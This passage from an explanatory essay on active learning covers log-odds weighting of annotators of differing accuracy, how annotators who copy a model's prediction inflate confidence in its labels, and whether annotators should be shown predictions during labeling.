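This gives the first annotator a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the second a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The program adds an annotator's weight for the label "high" and subtracts it for "low", then converts the total into a probability with the same formula as the income model.

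| First annotator (80%) | Second annotator (60%) | Total | Probability of high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +1.79 | 0.86 |
| High | Low | +0.98 | 0.73 |
| Low | High | −0.98 | 0.27 |
| Low | Low | −1.79 | 0.14 |

When the annotators disagree, the program uses the better annotator's answer but gives it less confidence than when they agree. This is better than weighting their answers equally, which would produce a tie.

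Now suppose the person earns more than $80,000, but the model predicts "low" and both annotators accept its answer. The total is −1.79, which gives "low" an 86% probability of being right. Any other positive weights would produce the same label, because both annotators chose it. If they had copied a model that is right on 55% of such cases, their shared label would be right 55% of the time. The formula gives 86% because it counts one prediction as two independent opinions.

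A third annotator might not be enough to correct the error. If someone with 80% accuracy labeled the case "high" without seeing the prediction, the total would rise to −0.41. The program would still give "low" a probability of 60%.

Practice scores measure how accurate people are without help, so an annotator who is right on 80% of practice cases may do much worse when a convincing wrong prediction is on the screen. A project could measure accuracy with the model's output visible, but would have to repeat the measurement as the model changed. It could also collect at least one label per case from someone who has not seen the prediction, and give less weight to labels that match a prediction the annotator saw.

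Collecting two labels per case doubles the cost, or halves the number of cases the model can learn from. Weighting each annotator's labels would also help little in a project like the income experiment, where each model had only one teacher, because giving all of one person's labels the same lower weight leaves their errors as influential as before relative to their correct answers. Ghai and colleagues point to proactive learning, which allows for several annotators who make mistakes and charge different amounts. But researchers have mostly tested active learning with simulated annotators, which do not copy the model unless someone programs them to.

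### Should annotators see predictions at all?

Published advice on whether to show annotators a model's predictions conflicts, even within one paper. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, a July 2026 review of visual tools, lists the balance between showing and hiding predictions as an open problem. Yet one of its design guidelines is to "always show prediction context during annotation", along with the model's confidence, so that annotators can focus on uncertain cases and disagreements. Of the 36 labeling systems in the review, 12 displayed predictions, two displayed only the true labels, and 22 displayed neither.

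There is less reason to show annotators predictions in active learning than in other kinds of labeling, because predictions mainly save effort on easy cases, which uncertainty sampling rarely selects. Predictions can still save time when there are dozens of possible labels, but with only two, typing an answer takes no longer than confirming one.

Hiding all the model's output prevents annotators from judging whether the model is ready. The trust ratings in the income experiment suggest a compromise. Annotators could label a batch of cases without help, then see the model's predictions and explanations for some of them once the labels are fixed. The predictions shown could not influence those labels, and annotators could still follow the model's progress. This would take extra time, and people with a low need for cognition might skip the review.

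Of these studies, only the income experiment compared showing and hiding a model's output while the model was learning. A project could run a similar comparison on its own annotators by hiding the output on a random share of queries and comparing rates of agreement. It would need about 400 labels with the output visible and 400 with it hidden to have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. If the project is concerned about annotators with low practice scores, all 800 labels would have to come from them.
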